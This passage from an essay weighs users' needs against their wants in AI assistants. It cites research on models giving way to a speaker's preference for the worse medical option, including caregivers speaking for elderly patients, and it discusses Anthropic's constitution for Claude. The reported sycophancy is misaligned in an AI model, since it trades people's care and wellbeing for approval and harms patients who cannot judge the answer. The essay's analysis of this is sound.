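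These figures are estimates, because Sharma and colleagues could see only what users wrote in the conversation and relied on a language model to classify it. They also cover only one company's users. But the last finding is what we would expect if McLeod is right that people have to infer their own needs. Someone who has come to believe a falsehood can't report that the assistant has harmed them, even if asked much later.

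The user also may not be the person who needs help. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) tested models on questions about medical care in which the speaker prefers the worse of the available options. It measured how much more often a model switched to that option than when the speaker expressed no preference. In 112 cases about the care of old people, the paper compared patients asking about their own care with caregivers asking on somebody's behalf. No model showed a clear difference in this measure between patients and caregivers, but one, Kimi K2.5, was clearly more inclined to agree with the worse option when the patient preferred it.

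A model that gives way when a patient insists on the worse option at least gives her what she wants, but if it gives way to a caregiver, it may serve only what the caregiver wants. For example, if Mrs Okafor's nephew asks an AI assistant whether she really needs her hearing aid repaired this month, she has no way to rate the answer.

### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Developers now say openly that they want assistants to aim for more than users' approval. In January 2026, Anthropic published Claude's constitution, a long document that describes the character and behaviour it wants Claude to have and that it uses in training. The document is evidence of Anthropic's aims, but any claim that Claude behaves this way needs separate evidence, such as Sharma and colleagues' study.

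Anthropic's constitution lists several things that Claude should attend to in order to be helpful. The first is the person's immediate desires, which Claude should interpret "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" probably wants a few to choose from, but someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want its argument changed. Claude should also consider the person's final goals. A programmer who asks Claude to fix one bug presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should mention any other bugs it notices. The answer should also meet unstated standards, such as staying in the programming language the person is already using.

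All of these are wants, although the later ones take more context to recognise. Anthropic then adds respect for people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and attention to their wellbeing, including their long-term wellbeing. Wellbeing is a matter of interests. The constitution has no separate category for needs in Wiggins's sense, but a need could come up under wellbeing or as an obstacle to one of the person's goals.

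Anthropic writes that technology can easily serve people's short-term interests at the expense of their long-term ones, and that it doesn't want Claude to do this. It wants people to return to Claude as they would to a good friend, because Claude makes their lives better. It considers reliance on Claude acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn how to write it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other people to turn to.

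This test resembles the considered self in Kleinberg and colleagues' model and has the same weakness. Mrs Okafor might reflect carefully and still endorse talking to an assistant every evening instead of ringing her sister, because she doesn't realise how much of her loneliness comes from not being able to hear on the telephone.

In the constitution, Anthropic also says it generally prefers cultivating good judgment to imposing strict rules, which it keeps for cases where mistakes would be very serious or judgment might not be reliable enough. One of its examples is a rule that Claude must always recommend professional help when someone brings up an emotional subject. If Claude followed this rule even when it didn't help the person, it might learn to care more about protecting itself than about "meeting the needs of the person in front of me". McDowell made a similar argument about kindness.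 Meehl would have asked how often Claude's judgment turned out better than the rule, which nobody can answer without first deciding what counts as better for the person.

Anthropic tells Claude to draw on what humanity has learned about being good for someone, rather than relying only on its own judgment or the user's. Anthropic says people generally regard flattery, manipulation and encouraging isolation as harmful, moralising as disrespectful, and honesty and support for a person's growth as signs of real care. These are normative assumptions of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann showed can't be inferred from any amount of behaviour. They give an assistant a reason to ask Mrs Okafor about her hearing before it helps her write to her sister, but they don't settle what it should do if she says her hearing is fine and she would like the letter now.
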